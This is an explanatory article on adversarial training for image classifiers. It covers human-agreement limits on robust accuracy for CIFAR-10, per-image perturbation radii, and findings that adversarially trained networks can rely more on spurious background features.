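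These differences are small, and the human agreement and robust accuracy scores each come from only 100 images. At that sample size, a score of 71% has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between joint training's 71% and standard training's 80% could be due to chance. The scores also fluctuated during training. At one point joint training reached 87% robust accuracy and 76% human agreement, but selecting that point for its test scores would exaggerate the method's success.

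Joint training can't eliminate the conflict while the radius is too large. For some digits, adversarial training assigns the original label to an edited image that the additional examples label differently. The network learns some exceptions from the 500 edits, but adversarial training still assigns the wrong label to other images near them.

### How high should robust accuracy go?

Perfect robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be undesirable if people see a different object in some of the attacked images. The human study by Bartoldson and colleagues gives a rough idea of how high robust accuracy can usefully go.

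On the 2,629 attacked images that the network misclassified, people's accuracy was on average 25% lower than on the unattacked versions, and every person's accuracy fell by at least 21%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated human accuracy on the full attacked test set by assuming that people would label the other 7,371 images correctly. This gives 90.46% for the average person and 85.31% for GPT-4.

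They reached a similar number by extrapolating from training runs. They fitted the loss with a formula that, for perfect synthetic training images, reduces to

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

N is the number of parameters in the network, D is the number of training images, and A, B, E, α and β are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving E, which implies that accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

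The match between the two estimates is suggestive, but it might be partly a coincidence. The formula extrapolates far beyond any network the researchers trained, and it can't predict which images would still be misclassified. These might not be the images that confuse people.

The 90.46% isn't a precise ceiling either, because it is lowered by mistakes people would make on small, blurry photos without any attack. The 727 images the study judged invalid suggest a limit of about 93%. Only about 280 of them clearly show another class. Those 280 or so all lie within the radius, so a network that was truly robust on more than about 97% of the test set would have to mislabel some of them.

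The real limit could be lower than any of these figures. For a classifier that always agreed with people, the highest possible robust accuracy is the share of test images whose smallest class-changing edit, ε*, is larger than 8/255. The attack searched only for images that fooled one network, so a search for edits that change the class people see could find more images with ε* at or below 8/255.

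Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the benchmark. Doing so raises estimated human accuracy to 96.46%, compared with 79.49% for their network, so most of the gap between people and networks remains. They also call for attacks that produce only images that still fit their original labels. Invalid images can also appear in training, which changing the benchmark would not fix.

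### A different radius for each image

A single radius is too large for some images and needlessly small for others. Suppose ε* is 0.25 for one digit and 0.45 for another. Training at a radius of 0.4 teaches the network to mislabel edits of the first digit, and training at 0.2 protects the second less than it safely could. Setting each image's radius slightly below its ε* would avoid both problems.

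ε* is hard to find because it depends on what people see. If someone turns one digit into another with an edit of 0.3, the original digit's ε* is at most 0.3, but a failed attempt shows very little because a better edit may exist. Repeating this for 50,000 training photos would require an enormous number of human labels.

A rule that is easier to apply would enlarge an image's radius for as long as the network can keep the correct label throughout it. But in the toy task of Tramèr and colleagues, a classifier that uses only x₂ keeps its label up to a radius of 0.99 for almost every example, although ε* is 0.5 for all of them. The rule would enlarge the radius further even though the classifier is already too invariant.

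Addepalli and colleagues' CIFAR-10 method, described earlier, changes the answer the network is trained to give instead of shrinking the radius, but it also needs a way to guess which perturbations change what people see.

Even correct radii might not be enough, because MNIST networks trained at a radius of only 0.1 missed more class changes than an undefended network did.

### Relying on the background

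Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy when a pattern from the training data stops predicting the class. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) studies spurious features, such as water behind a duck, which accompany a class in the training data without defining it.

Their theory uses a linear model that predicts a number Y from features X with weights θ. An attacker who can change X by up to ε in an ℓp norm raises the squared error to

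$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\big(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2=\big(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

The attack therefore acts as a penalty on the weights, proportional to the Euclidean length of the weight vector for an ℓ2 attack and to the sum of the weights' absolute values for an ℓ∞ attack.

To see why this favours spurious features, suppose the object and the background each supply one feature, and the two features are almost always equal. A model can put a weight of 1 on the object's feature, or a weight of ½ on each.

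| Weights (object, background) | Penalty, ℓ2 attack | Penalty, ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | ε | ε |
| (½, ½) | 0.71ε | ε |

Against an ℓ2 attack, using the background lowers the penalty, because the attacker has to divide a fixed budget between two features. An ℓ∞ attacker can change both features by the full budget, so splitting the weight between them doesn't lower the penalty. But if the background feature takes values three times as large, a weight of ⅓ on it has the same effect on the output as a weight of 1 on the other feature, and cuts the ℓ∞ penalty to a third. In simulations with two core features and three spurious ones, Moayeri and colleagues found that reliance on spurious features grew with the radius under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, but appeared under ℓ∞ attacks only when the spurious features were on a larger scale.

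They then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, across two ResNet sizes, two norms and five radii for each norm. One test pastes objects onto new backgrounds and compares accuracy on backgrounds from other photos of the same class with accuracy on backgrounds from random photos. Another, Waterbirds, involves classifying birds as land birds or water birds. In its training images, 95% of the birds appear on a matching background, and the test measures how much accuracy falls when the background doesn't match.

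| Test | ℓ2-robust networks with a larger drop than the standard network | ℓ∞-robust networks with a larger drop |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped backgrounds | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The drops in accuracy generally grew with the radius. For a ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 radius of 5, random backgrounds reduced accuracy by 18.9% of its starting value, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50. As the theory predicts, the effect is much more consistent for ℓ2 training than for ℓ∞ training, where an increase in five out of ten cases is no evidence of a general one.

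Adding noise to the object or to its surroundings gave a similar result. On RIVAL10, robust networks were less sensitive to the object relative to the background, and for ℓ2 training this relative sensitivity fell as the radius grew. On a larger set with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the same trend appeared for ℓ2 training but not for ℓ∞. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that backgrounds differ less between 1,000 fine-grained classes than between ten broad ones, so a smaller perturbation can make one background resemble another.

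Lower accuracy in general could explain some of these drops, so they also tested the networks on two other sets of photos and divided each network's accuracy there by its ordinary accuracy. This ratio was about the same for robust and standard networks on ImageNet photos with added noise or blur, which keep objects on their usual backgrounds. Robust networks had a lower ratio on ObjectNet, which contains photos of household objects taken in people's homes. This fits a greater reliance on the background, but the lower ratio could also come from trouble with ObjectNet's unusual viewpoints and rotations.

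A network has a sensitivity failure when it changes its answer because the background changed, since the object and the true label stay the same. The same network can also be too invariant to the object. These experiments don't test for that, which would require keeping the background, replacing the object, and counting how often the network keeps its old answer.

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) builds on the finding that adversarial training can make networks less reliable when the data shift. It also notes the common view that perturbing the training images pushes a network away from non-robust features. Spurious features can be robust, and this effect would not remove those that are.

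A colour experiment by Moayeri and colleagues illustrates this. They slightly raised one colour channel across whole CIFAR-10 images, making most images from five classes redder and most from the other five greener. The tint has nothing to do with what an image shows, but networks trained on images with a stronger link between tint and class were more accurate under attack, as long as the test images kept that link. The gain in accuracy was up to four times as large under attack as on clean images.
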